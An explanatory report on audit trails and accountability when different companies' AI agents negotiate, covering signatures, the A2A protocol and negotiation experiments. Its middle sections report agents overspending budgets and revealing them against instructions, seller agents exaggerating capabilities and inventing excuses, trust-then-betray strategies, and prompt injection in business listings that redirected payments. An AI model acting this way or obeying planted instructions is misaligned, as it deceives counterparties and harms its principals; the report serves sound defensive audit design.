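# Auditing and accountability when AI agents of different organisations deal with each other

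## What has to be recorded when two companies' agents make a deal?

An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans and takes actions, such as sending an offer or placing an order, without a human approving each step. It plans a step, acts through the tools its operator has connected to it, reads the outcome and plans again. An agent's principal is the organisation or person it acts for. When two companies deal through agents, each company is a principal, and its counterparty is the other company together with that company's agent. Delegation means passing authority from a principal to an agent, or from one agent to another.

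Auditing a deal between two companies' agents means reconstructing what each company authorised, what the agents wrote to each other and what they did. The linked records that let a third party do this are called an audit trail. People who negotiate a deal can usually fill gaps in the paperwork from memory, but agents may negotiate without anyone reading their messages, and each company holds only its own part of the record.

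### Where companies already deal through agents

When companies have used agents to negotiate so far, the other side has mostly been human. The best-known case is the retailer Walmart, which uses negotiation software from Pactum, a California company. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* described the early version in April 2023 as a chatbot that bargained over smaller contracts for equipment Walmart uses rather than sells. Pactum claimed at the time that the software had negotiated with 2,000 suppliers simultaneously and saved Walmart 3% on average. Roughly 75% of suppliers reportedly preferred the bot to a human buyer.

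The current figures are vaguer. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) cites a claim on Pactum's website that its bots extended Walmart's payment terms across thousands of suppliers. Pactum (2026) says its customers include over 50 of the world's largest enterprises. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) lists Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone as firms that run AI negotiators at scale, with binding terms. The numbers come from the vendor and count customers and suppliers, not deals. They are enough to show that the practice is established among large buyers, but not how much of any company's purchasing is done this way.

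Deals with a company's agent on each side are much rarer. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report by Gradient Institute for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, note that the suppliers in Walmart's Pactum negotiations are still human. They call the two-sided version "a near-term extension of a working system". Freight looks similar, with HappyRobot's agents negotiating rates for operators such as DHL, mostly with human carriers. Reid and colleagues also conclude, from consultations with marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026, that companies rarely connect agents to one another by design, even internally. They base this on a modest number of conversations (they thank ten people for them), not a survey.

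Walmart also provides the nearest live example of software from different companies dealing with each other, this time as the seller. CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* reported that in October 2026 the company launched an "Agent Gateway", through which assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can search its stock and complete purchases. Shoppers can cap what an agent spends, require approval for each transaction and see its purchases separately from their own. By late November, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta's Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026), Meta's agent Muse was passing shopping lists to the gateway, and Walmart's system was finding the products. The buyer in these cases is a consumer, and neither account describes any bargaining. For now, contract negotiation between two companies' agents happens mostly in experiments.

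### The server purchase

Reid and colleagues give an example of how such a deal could go wrong. A company that wants server hardware sends a procurement agent to an online marketplace, where each supplier has a selling agent. The company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000. Maintenance problems stretch the talks over a few days. Partway through, the company realises that it meant to authorise $10,000 and corrects the limit in its identity and access management system, the software that records who may do what. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, and it closes the deal above the new limit, at, say, $14,500. Reid and colleagues do not give the closing price, so this figure is invented for illustration.

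The $14,500 price was within the agent's authority on the first day and outside it on the last, so the case depends on whether the correction or the acceptance came first. The correction is recorded in the buyer's permissions system, where the seller cannot see it, while the acceptance is in the messages, which both companies presumably have. To the seller, the deal looks normal because an agent with a valid account agreed to a price. The buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process, and whoever runs it will want evidence.

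Discussions of "agent audit" tend to conflate logging, verification, attribution and accountability, but a company can log a great deal and still have little accountability. Logging is recording events as they happen. Verification is checking that the log is genuine and unaltered. In the server purchase, for example, the seller may suspect that the buyer regretted the deal, lowered the limit afterwards and backdated the entry. Attribution connects the outcome to those who produced it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines accountability as the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility if it did not.

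Attribution covers two questions: which organisation an agent and its actions belong to (principal attribution), and which agent, message or decision produced the outcome (causal attribution). In the server purchase, principal attribution is trivial if the marketplace ties every account to a verified company. It fails where several parties share credentials, where an agent serves many principals and nobody logs which one it was serving, or where nothing links the agent's identity to an owner.

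Working out the cause is harder, even in this simple case. The one-off check let the deal through, but the mistaken $20,000 created the problem, and without the maintenance delay the agent might have closed the deal before anyone changed the limit. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations: the records have gaps, the records are complete but the decisive step is hard to find, or there is no decisive step because the harm arose from many individually reasonable actions. Better record-keeping can help with the first two, but it cannot identify a decisive step in the third.

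### Hashes, signatures and what they prove

Verification relies largely on two tools from cryptography. One is the hash, a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data changes. Someone who kept the hash of Monday's log can recompute it on Friday and compare the two to see whether the log has changed. The comparison does not show who changed it or why.

A digital signature is a mark that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If the buyer's agent signs its acceptance, the seller can show an arbitrator that the holder of that key agreed to those exact terms. If someone later changed $14,500 to $9,500 in the signed terms, the check would fail.

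The two are usually combined. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) presents a recording tool, K-Veritas, that reduces everything it captured in a session to one 64-character hash. It sends only the hash, not the underlying data, to a separate service, which signs it. The person whose work the tool records never holds the signing key.

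Signatures are the usual way to achieve non-repudiation, which means that a party cannot credibly deny having sent, received or done what the record shows. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes two levels. Key-holder non-repudiation proves that the holder of a private key produced a signature, and current methods achieve it reliably. Intent non-repudiation would also prove that a human understood and intended the specific effect. That is an open problem, because the agent gets from the task a person approved to the action it takes through the model's probabilistic reasoning, which leaves no cryptographic trace. In the server purchase, a signature would prove that the buyer's agent accepted $14,500, assuming that nobody else had its key, but not that anyone at the buyer still wanted to spend that much.

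A company that signs the log of its own agent's actions commits itself to the log's accuracy and will find it awkward to produce a different version later. But the signature has a similar limit, because it does not prove that the logged action took place, as Reid and colleagues point out.

### Why the logs stop joining up

Reid and colleagues classify deployments by the minimum governance that any two agents in them share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment, under rules they agree among themselves or accept from a platform. Open environments have no central authority, and an agent may not know which principal its counterparty acts for, or even whether the counterparty is an agent. A company moves between these settings by choosing where to operate, regardless of its technical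 ability. The server purchase takes place under federated governance, with the marketplace setting the rules.

When a single organisation runs everything, a poor audit trail is its own fault, and it can fix the problem by giving each agent a persistent identity, tying that identity to a named owner and logging every message and handover. When a second organisation is involved, each company's logs, identities, permissions and monitoring stay within that company, and they cannot be combined unless someone has built a way to do so. Reid and colleagues call the result a broken attribution chain.

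Suppose the arbitrator in the server purchase obtains both companies' logs. The buyer may have logged the agent under an internal name and the seller may have logged it under a marketplace account, so somebody has to show that the two are the same. The buyer's clock may put the correction two minutes before the acceptance while the seller's clock runs three minutes slow. Neither company has much reason to trust the other's log. The companies may also use a field label such as "deadline" or "authorised" to mean different things, so their logs may conflict about what the agents settled even if both are complete and unaltered.

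Reid and colleagues propose a shared identity system, a common log in which participants can detect tampering, and records that each company signs for its own agents. All three remedies need cooperation from the other company or the platform. In an open environment, there may be nobody to issue identities, and a log entry that no one can tie to a company is of little use in a dispute.

A poor record also does more harm when a deal is between two companies. Inside one company, a manager who finds an unauthorised order can often cancel it. Once a counterparty has shipped goods or allocated stock because of a deal, the buyer cannot undo the deal alone. It has to persuade someone, using evidence that the other side will accept.

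### What a sufficient record contains

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor has to deliver, which they write as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Here s is the action under audit, c is the context in which it occurred, ν is the ruling ("comply" or "violate" under a stated policy), r is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ is the guarantee that protects the supporting record. Each element requires a different property of the system, and a verdict missing any element is incomplete or untrustworthy.

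The property behind s is action recoverability, which means that the record includes the actions that matter, in enough detail to reconstruct them. The paper measures presence and detail separately because a log can show that an agent queried a database but omit the query and the answer. An entry reading "order placed", without price, quantity or delivery terms, would have the same defect. The paper requires a record only of actions that bear on a policy, such as tool calls, external requests, approvals and delegations, and not of everything inside the model.

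Lifecycle coverage means recording the context around each action. In the paper's example, an agent tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the message and gets human approval on the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the sent email cannot tell whether the agent passed the check normally or evaded it. In the server purchase, the context includes the interruptions for maintenance. An auditor would want to know whether the agent resumed the talks on its old permissions, and whether anything prompted it to recheck them.

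Policy checkability is the property that ordinary logs seem most likely to lack without anyone noticing. When an auditor tests a rule against a record, Nian and colleagues allow three outcomes: comply, violate, or undecidable. They prove that a rule is undecidable if it needs a field that is missing from every recorded step that could bear on the rule, however many other events the log contains.

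To test the rule that an agent may not accept a price above the limit in force at the moment of acceptance, an auditor needs the price, the time of acceptance and the limit at that time. The buyer's agent read its limit only once, so its own log would contain the $14,500 price, the time of acceptance and a $20,000 limit from days earlier. That log alone can't show whether the agent followed the rule. A careless auditor, or an automated check that used whatever limit it found, would pass the deal as compliant, which is worse than reaching no conclusion.

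Responsibility attribution, the property behind r, requires the full chain from the user through the agent to any tool or outside service it called, including human approvals along the way. Evidence integrity, behind σ, underpins the other four, since a record that someone can silently edit supports no finding at all. Nian and colleagues grade it in four levels:

- no protection;
- append-only storage, where nobody can delete or reorder entries;
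- hash-chaining, where hashes link the entries so that a change to one breaks the links after it;
- signed entries, which a third party can verify without relying on the system that produced them.

Between rival companies only signed entries look adequate, because everything weaker asks the counterparty to trust the record-keeper's system.

The framework defines auditability for an execution and its record, using thresholds that each deployment sets for itself, but a deal between two companies leaves two records. Each record could do well on all five properties under its own company's policies, and an outsider could still fail to reconstruct the deal. Nian and colleagues also concede that their measure of lifecycle coverage cannot, by itself, distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that nobody recorded.

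Keita and Homan address that last difficulty. Most of their paper concerns faked results in computer science, but one section extends the argument to agents. They first designate the actions that an agent must account for, such as messages, tool calls and the creation of sub-agents. For each of these actions, the record must bind together the agent's identity, the inputs and outputs as observed at the time, and the action's position in the sequence. No one, including the agent and its operator, must be able to deny or change any of these without a verifier rejecting the record and locating the altered entry. Non-repudiation for agents then consists of three guarantees: existence (this agent performed the action), content (these were its inputs and outputs) and order (it came at this point in the sequence).

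They also add completeness, which means that no designated action can take effect before its entry exists. Something outside the agent has to block the action until then. Instructing the agent to keep a log is not enough, because a bug or a dishonest operator could cause it to act without making the entry. The delay does not appear to be much of a problem, at least for purchasing. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for checking actions before execution and writing tamper-evident records of them.

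The definition has a gap when applied to the server purchase. The deal became unauthorised when a person made a correction in a permissions system, and even a complete record of both agents' actions would omit that correction because no agent took part in it. The record therefore has to cover changes of authority as well as agents' actions, in one sequence. It should also show whether messages were received, not only that they were sent, since the dispute may be over whether the other side got a notice.

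A company also has reason not to show its counterparty everything. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on audit design, and in a negotiation it is a serious one. The seller, for example, would benefit from knowing that the buyer's limit was once $20,000. Reid and colleagues mention a partial answer, cryptographic claims with selective disclosure, which would let an agent certify that it has enough funds without revealing its balance.

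### A checklist

A protocol or log design that is meant to make such deals auditable should allow a "yes" to each of these questions:

1. Parties: can each company check which organisation the other's agent belongs to?
2. Authority: does the record include the limit in force at the moment of commitment, and every earlier change to it, with its time and author?
3. Terms: does it preserve offers and acceptances in full, both as sent and as received?
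4. Context: does it include refusals, retries, interruptions, human approvals and delegation to other agents?
5. Order: can an outsider place events from both companies, including changes of authority, in a single sequence?
6. Integrity: would an outsider detect it if either company, or the operator of the log, altered or deleted an entry?
7. Completeness: does something other than the agent itself prevent a commitment from taking effect before its entry exists?
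8. Joint use: can a third party combine the two companies' records and test a rule against them, without either company learning the other's negotiating limits?

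## What goes wrong when agents negotiate with each other?

Companies still rarely put an agent on each side of a negotiation, so the evidence on how such negotiations fail comes mostly from experiments. In most of these, no goods or money change hands. The exception is a market that the AI company Anthropic ran among its own staff.

### Worse deals that people did not notice

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which AI agents traded on behalf of 69 employees in San Francisco. In December 2025 the company's model, Claude, interviewed each employee for under ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The answers became the agent's instructions, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's Slack workspace without consulting anyone. More than 500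 items were listed, and the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

Anthropic ran three other versions of the market in parallel, purely for research. In the real market and one of the copies, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. There, people represented by Opus closed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which is a lot when the median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was, to the same buyer. Anthropic cautions that the price figures might overstate Opus's advantage if its agents also found better opportunities.

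The people with weaker agents mostly did not notice. Participants gave Opus's deals an average fairness rating of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. That split is consistent with no preference, but the sample is too small to rule one out. The fairness ratings are better evidence that people did not notice, although a deal can seem fair to someone who could have got a better one.

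A complete record of the $38 bike sale would contain nothing suspicious. The loss shows up only in comparison with the $65 sale, and Anthropic could compare the two because it ran the same market four times. To make a similar comparison in its ordinary business, a company would need the prices its agents obtained across many comparable deals and the model and version on each side. It can log its own model, but its counterparties have little reason to disclose theirs.

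Labelling models "strong" or "weak" would not be enough to predict which agent gets the better deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The agents bargained over the quantity and price of a supply contract, and only the buyer had private information about demand. Against the same seller, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 captured 37.9% of the joint gain as a buyer and the weaker GPT-5-mini captured 35.2%, which fits Anthropic's result. The pattern did not hold across providers. Alibaba's most capable Qwen model kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to other providers' top models, the worst result of any seller in those pairings.

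The two experiments also gave different results on whether instructions matter. Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or sales. Liang and Xu varied how impatient the instructions told each agent to be. Among the factors they manipulated, this accounted for 90% of the variation in how the two sides split the gain. Both findings can be right because the instructions were quite different, but the second is reason enough to keep an agent's instructions in the record.

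### Taking the first offer

In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers built a larger market, with up to 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses. Agents for the customers shopped for restaurant meals or contractors' services, and agents for the businesses sold them. The buying agents searched, asked businesses for details, received proposals and paid for one. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible outcome for customers.

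Every model favoured the proposal that arrived first, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and the third hardly ever. Bansal and colleagues report that responding first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although their figures for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market (60% against 13.3%) give only a 4.5-fold one. A supplier could therefore gain more by responding faster than by lowering its price. The order of the search results made little difference to the stronger models.

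More choice also made outcomes worse. When the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned.

A purchase order contains only the winning offer, so an auditor cannot tell from it whether the agent accepted the first offer without comparing others. The buyer's record would also need every proposal with its arrival time, the time of the decision, and the search results the agent never followed up. Even then, the first offer may have been the best one in any single deal, so an auditor would have to look for a pattern across many purchases. The losing suppliers see none of this data, so any complaint from them depends on the buyer or the marketplace having kept it.

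No one appears to have rerun this exact test with 2026 models, but related studies suggest that order still matters. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures how much more an AI shopping agent will pay because of a seller's marketing cues, found a strong bias towards earlier options. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, requires a model to pass a check for the first-proposal effect before its choices count as preferences.

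The most informative result is from *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), in which agents running on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose among ten data tools listed in random order. When the descriptions made the tools distinguishable, the agents picked the first one 8% to 25% of the time, not far from the 10% expected by chance. When the descriptions were nearly identical, they picked it 61% to 79% of the time. Newer models may therefore rely on list order mainly when they have little other information. However, this result concerns position in a list, not the order in which suppliers answer.

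### Exceeding authority

In the server purchase, the buyer's agent overspent because it relied on an old limit, but an agent can also overspend when its instructions state its limit. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Automated but Risky Game* with nine models, including several from OpenAI and DeepSeek and two small Qwen models. Each model bargained as buyer and as seller against every other, over 50 real products, from electronics to houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which the researchers had estimated with GPT-4o. They gave the buyer one of five budgets, from 120% of the retail price down to 80% of the wholesale cost. With the lowest budget, any deal would put the buyer over budget or the seller below cost.

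Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model, went over budget in 11.76% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.25%. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest rate, at 0.36%. Even o3, the best negotiator overall, overspent in 2.73% of cases. As sellers, the models accepted prices below cost at rates from 0.31% (o4-mini) to 7.91% (Qwen2.5-7B).

Some bad deals stayed within the limit. When the budget was generous, several models paid more than the listed retail price, often after the seller asked for the budget and the buyer's agent disclosed it despite being told not to unless necessary. Agents with larger budgets also settled sooner and won discounts up to 9 percentage points smaller than agents with tight budgets did. If the agent in the server purchase behaved the same way, the mistaken $20,000 limit would have raised the price as well as allowing it. Other agents kept asking for reductions after the seller had named its lowest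 price, until the negotiation reached its 30-round cap.

Zhu and colleagues also estimated how much money a principal loses by using a weaker agent. Weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more, and weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less, than when DeepSeek-R1 acted for both sides. These figures come from the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so the results probably depend mostly on a few expensive properties.

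Newer models make far fewer of the most basic errors. Liang and Xu counted how often an agent accepted a contract that would lose money for the side it represented. The weakest tier of models did so in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6% and the top tier never. The instructions made this error easier to avoid because they included the formulas for calculating profit. In real purchasing, an agent may have to work out its costs from several systems with conflicting figures.

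Poor bargaining seems to be more persistent. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) reports that general-purpose frontier models selling to several buyers at once concede too readily instead of finding out which buyers would pay more. It attributes this to training that rewards politeness and cooperation.

An auditor can detect overspending, as in the server purchase, by comparing the price with the limit in force, but needs the seller's own cost figure to detect a sale below cost. An inflated price within budget is harder to spot because the final terms comply with the limit. An auditor would need the retail price at the time and the message in which the agent revealed its budget. Stalled negotiations produce no contract, so the record has to cover failed talks too. None of these experiments changed a limit during a negotiation, so they don't show how often an agent would miss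 a correction like the one in the server purchase.

### Agreeing on a word but not its meaning

Suppose the agents in the server purchase agree on a deadline of 30 June. The buyer's system treats this as the day the servers must arrive, while the seller's treats it as the day they must leave the warehouse. Reid and colleagues call this a silent failure because each agent acts on its own reading and neither has a reason to object. A common message format does not solve the problem, because it can require a "deadline" field without defining the word. Reid and colleagues add that OWASP, a software security organisation, has warned that a hostile agent could exploit such differences.

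The market experiments provide almost no evidence of how common this is. The same research team wrote the instructions and message formats for both sides, so the agents had no separate company vocabularies to confuse. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the agents also negotiated only over price.

An arbitrator could not detect the misunderstanding from the messages alone, even if they were complete and unaltered. The record would also need to include the definition each company's system attached to the field on the day of the deal, and what each agent did next, such as the shipping date the seller booked. The arbitrator could then see that the companies had different dates in mind and when the difference began to matter.

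Reid and colleagues suggest that a marketplace define key terms in its rules and that both agents issue a structured statement of the terms before they commit. These statements would be a useful record only if they spelled out what the terms mean. If both read "deadline: 30 June", the agents could still understand the deadline differently, and the record would not show it.

### Deception that no principal ordered

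A company that intends to deal fairly may still have an agent that deals unfairly. Reid and colleagues attribute this to the gap between what a principal specifies and how the model interprets the task as it runs. For example, an agent told to get a good price may exaggerate a rival offer even if nobody suggested it. They describe agents in simulations that misstated their bargaining position. They also describe a slower strategy in which an agent builds trust over several deals and breaks it when the most money is at stake.

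Tang and colleagues provide the most detailed recent evidence, although their experiment concerns product listings, not bargaining. They took 20 real data tools, ten each for Amazon and Instagram, and ran each one beforehand to see which data it could return, such as a price or a rating. They then gave each tool a selling agent, which rewrote the tool's description over 19 rounds. The agent could see the original description, a sample of the tool's real output and competitors' descriptions. Its only instruction was to get the tool selected more often, with no mention of honesty or exaggeration.

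With all five models tested, the sellers added claims that their tools could not support. The original Amazon descriptions listed an average of 0.4 types of data that the tool failed to return for most products. By the end, this average had risen to between 0.9 and 1.6 with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and to 5.6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Buyers could still find tools that worked with the first four models. With Gemini, the sellers also copied one another until their descriptions were nearly the same, and the share of Amazon questions that buyers got answered fell from 89% to about 30%, roughly what they would get by choosing tools at random.

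The exaggeration became mild when Tang and colleagues added one sentence telling the Gemini sellers to claim only what their tools returned. Such an instruction may not always work. In a 2026 simulation by Yang and colleagues, which Tang and colleagues cite, sellers told to beat a rival invented product features even after being told to be honest.

Some false statements have no commercial purpose. In Project Deal, one agent explained a slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. An auditor who found that message would need to know whether the employee had mentioned a move in the interview, since the agent might have been repeating what it was told.

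Tang and colleagues separate these possibilities by checking each claim against both the sample output the selling agent had seen and what the tool actually returned. A claim that fails only the second check is an honest mistake, while one that fails the first contradicts information the agent had. A dispute over a negotiation would call for the same comparison, so the record would have to contain the claim, the information the agent had when it made the claim, and its instructions, which would show whether the principal asked for the exaggeration. The buyer has the claim and can often establish that it was false, but the information and instructions are in the seller's systems.

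### Instructions planted in a message

An agent has to read its counterparty's messages, which can contain instructions written to make it act against its own principal. Bansal and colleagues tested this by planting such instructions in the descriptions of some businesses in their market. The instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller open models to send all payments to the manipulative business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most attempts. Ordinary sales tricks, such as invented awards and fake reviews, also worked on the weaker models.

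A counterparty's agent may send instructions that the counterparty's own staff didn't write. Reid and colleagues describe instructions that spread from agent to agent, so a supplier's compromised agent passes them to customers without the supplier knowing. They cite a count of 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. According to a separate disclosure, the platform also let people change existing posts without logging in.

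The Moltbook flaw shows why a link to the source is poor evidence, since the text may have changed by the time an investigator follows it. The record needs an exact copy of what the agent received, including any text hidden from human readers, along with where it came from and what the agent did afterwards. Reid and colleagues recommend stripping hidden text from incoming material and rephrasing messages before they reach other agents, but a company that logs only the cleaned version will have deleted the proof of any attack.

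### How much of this applies to real procurement?

The experiments left out much of what protects companies when they buy from each other. Liang and Xu excluded approval rules, cost databases and human sign-off so that they could observe the models' own behaviour. Tang and colleagues hid vendors' names and sales figures so that buyers could not choose by reputation. In Bansal and colleagues' market, neither side learned from earlier deals. Project Deal involved real goods and real people, but the people were volunteers trading with colleagues, and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive.

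These omissions probably make overspending look worse than it would be in real purchasing. A purchasing system that blocks any order above the limit would stop most of the violations that Zhu and colleagues counted, whatever the agent had agreed to, provided the check ran before the agreement became binding. The models they tested are also well out of date. Their percentages are more useful for comparing models under the same conditions than for predicting a company's losses.

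Contracts and repeat dealing offer less protection against the other failures. A precise definition of "deadline" in a framework contract helps only if both companies' systems use it. Reputation deters a supplier from exaggerating only if its customers find out. In Project Deal, the people with weaker agents mostly failed to notice their losses, even when they could compare the results of all four markets. A longer relationship also gives an agent more opportunity to build trust and then exploit it. Reid and colleagues note that reputation systems also depend on persistent identity, since an agent with a bad history could otherwise return under a new name.

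Real negotiations may also be harder than the simulated ones. They involve warranties, service levels and penalties as well as price, and a counterparty has far more to gain from manipulation than a colleague selling a used bike does. Measuring how often the failures occur would require records from both sides of real deals, including talks that ended without a deal, and companies have little incentive to share those with researchers.

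## What do agent messaging protocols record?

Any record of a deal between two companies' agents starts with the messages the agents exchanged. With a shared protocol (a published set of rules for how software from different makers communicates), companies don't have to invent a format for these messages each time. The main protocol for messages between agents is Agent2Agent (A2A). A second, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects agents to tools and data.

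Google published A2A in April 2025 and donated it that June to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026) dates the final text of version 1.0 to 12 March 2026. That version still seems to be current, since MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* list it for a release of 2 November 2026. In the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*, a Google executive puts adoption at more than 150 organisations, a figure that does not count the deals between them.

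The A2A specification distinguishes requirements ("must"), recommendations that a developer can set aside for good reason ("should") and options ("may"). Most of what an auditor would want is recommended or optional.

### Four objects and two identifiers

In every A2A exchange, one side, the client, sends requests and the other, the server, answers them. In the server purchase, the buyer's agent would be the client and the seller's agent would be the server.

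The protocol defines four main objects. An Agent Card is a file that the server publishes, normally at a fixed address on its own web domain, to describe what its agent can do and how to reach it. A Message is one turn of communication. A Task is a unit of work with a status, such as "working" or "completed". An Artifact is something the task produced, such as a document.

The server generates a task ID for every new task. A context ID, usually also generated by the server, groups the tasks and messages in one conversation.

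### A negotiation, field by field

Before asking for a price, the buyer's agent fetches the seller's card. The card must include a name, a description, a version number, the agent's skills, its addresses and a few technical settings. The field for the provider's name and website is optional, so the card need not identify the company behind the agent. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* describes a trimmed version with only five fields, which include neither the provider nor a signature.

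The seller gets no card in return, because A2A requires one only from the server. The seller identifies the buyer's agent by the credentials sent with each request, which the companies arrange outside the protocol.

The request for a quotation is a Message with three required fields: an ID created by the sender, a role and the content. The role shows only whether the message came from the client or the server. The content can be text, a file, a link to a file or structured data, so the buyer could ask for delivery by 30 June in a sentence or in a labelled field. A Message has no field for the time of sending or for a signature. Either side can put such details in an optional metadata field, but the other side does not have to understand them.

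The seller's agent can reply with a single Message or open a Task. Ghumare points out that a Message alone creates no task, so the buyer cannot look up the reply on the server later. A Task must have an ID and a current status, while its message history, artifacts and context ID are optional.

Suppose the seller quotes $16,000 (an invented figure, like the closing price and the counter-offer below). The specification recommends delivering results as artifacts, so the quotation should be an Artifact. An Artifact needs only an ID and some content, and it has no field reserved for a date, a price or an expiry. If the seller sends its terms as a link to a PDF, there is also no field for the file's hash, and the seller could replace the file without changing the link.

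How the buyer's counter-offer of $13,500 is recorded depends on the status the seller's agent gave the task. If it chose "input required", the buyer's agent sends the counter-offer in another Message with the same task ID. If it marked the task "completed" when it delivered the quotation, the task accepts no further messages and the buyer's agent has to start a new one. The two tasks are then linked only if the buyer's agent repeats the context ID or includes a reference to the earlier task, which the specification recommends. An arbitrator who asked the seller for a single task could therefore receive only part of the negotiation.

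The seller replies with a quotation of $14,500 and the buyer's agent accepts. A2A has no message type for an offer or an acceptance, so the acceptance is an ordinary Message whose content means "we accept". The Message has a field for referring to earlier tasks but none for identifying the quotation being accepted. The seller's agent may then mark the task "completed", which in A2A means that the work finished successfully, not that the companies have a contract.

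Companies that want an unambiguous acceptance have to define one themselves, for example as an A2A extension (an agreed addition to the standard fields). The separate Agent Payments Protocol adds mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy or pay for.

### What the seller has to keep

A2A does not require the seller's server to hold a full transcript. The server's agent decides which messages go into a task's history, and messages from before the task existed may be missing. The specification states that "Messages MUST NOT be considered a reliable delivery mechanism for critical information." A client must not rely on the history unless the two sides have a separate agreement about it.

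The specification sets no minimum retention period either. It allows for tasks that have expired or that the server has purged, and servers may delete old contexts under their own policies, which they should document. According to Ghumare, the standard developer software stores tasks in memory by default, so a restart erases them. He advises switching to a database for anything a customer uses. In the server purchase, if the seller's system used the default settings and restarted during the talks, the early offers may have disappeared before the deal closed.

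Changes of status are even easier to lose than messages. A task holds only its current status, with an optional timestamp, though in practice a server needs the timestamp to sort tasks when it lists them. An early version of A2A, 0.2.1, had a placeholder for a future history of status changes, but version 1.0 has none. The record of a completed task therefore may not show that the task spent two days waiting for input. The buyer's agent can log each status update as it arrives, and the server must send updates in the order it generated them. However, the agent can miss some updates if it disconnects and reconnects.

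After the deal, the buyer can request the task again, or list its tasks if it has lost the ID, but it gets whatever the seller's server holds at that moment. It should therefore save exact copies of the card, every message and every artifact as they arrive, along with any linked files. A2A does not require a client to keep any of this.

The saved copies should also include the protocol version, because version 1.0 renamed the task statuses and changed how content types are marked in messages. MuleSoft's connector moved to the new format only in August 2026, so a company's records from that year may be in two formats.

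### Signatures stop at the card

Signing an Agent Card is optional. A seller that signs one first converts it to a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same text, then signs everything except the signature field. The signature includes a key ID and may include a web address where the client can find the public key. Clients should verify at least one signature before they trust a card, but they don't have to.

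The check helps against an attack called shadowing, which Ghumare describes, drawing on work by the security company Palo Alto Networks. The attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address where clients send requests. If the attacker also copies the original signature, it won't match the altered card, and the check will detect this. But the attacker could sign the fake card with their own key, so the buyer still has to find out whose key it is.

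A2A messages, tasks and artifacts have no signature field. The protocol relies on encrypted connections and on the credentials sent with each request. These can assure each side during the exchange that it is connected to the right system, but they leave no proof that a third party could check later. Either company could edit its saved copy of the $14,500 acceptance, and an arbitrator with two conflicting copies could not tell from the protocol's data which was genuine. A signed agent card would not help, because the signature covers the agent's description, not what the agent later agreed to.

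An A2A history can rank at the lowest of the four levels that Nian and colleagues use for the integrity of evidence, because the specification does not even require append-only storage.

### What tracing adds

The specification gives a few lines of advice on auditing. Agents should log security-relevant events, such as failed logins and refused requests, and provide audit trails for "sensitive operations". The specification does not define a sensitive operation or state what an audit trail should contain, and it gives the counterparty no right to see the trail. Tracing appears only among the guiding principles.

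A2A's separate guide to enterprise features recommends that clients and servers take part in distributed tracing, which follows one request through several systems. *Enterprise Implementation of A2A*, a later version of the guide, recommends that both sides log task IDs and trace details, and that they audit events such as task creation or critical status changes.

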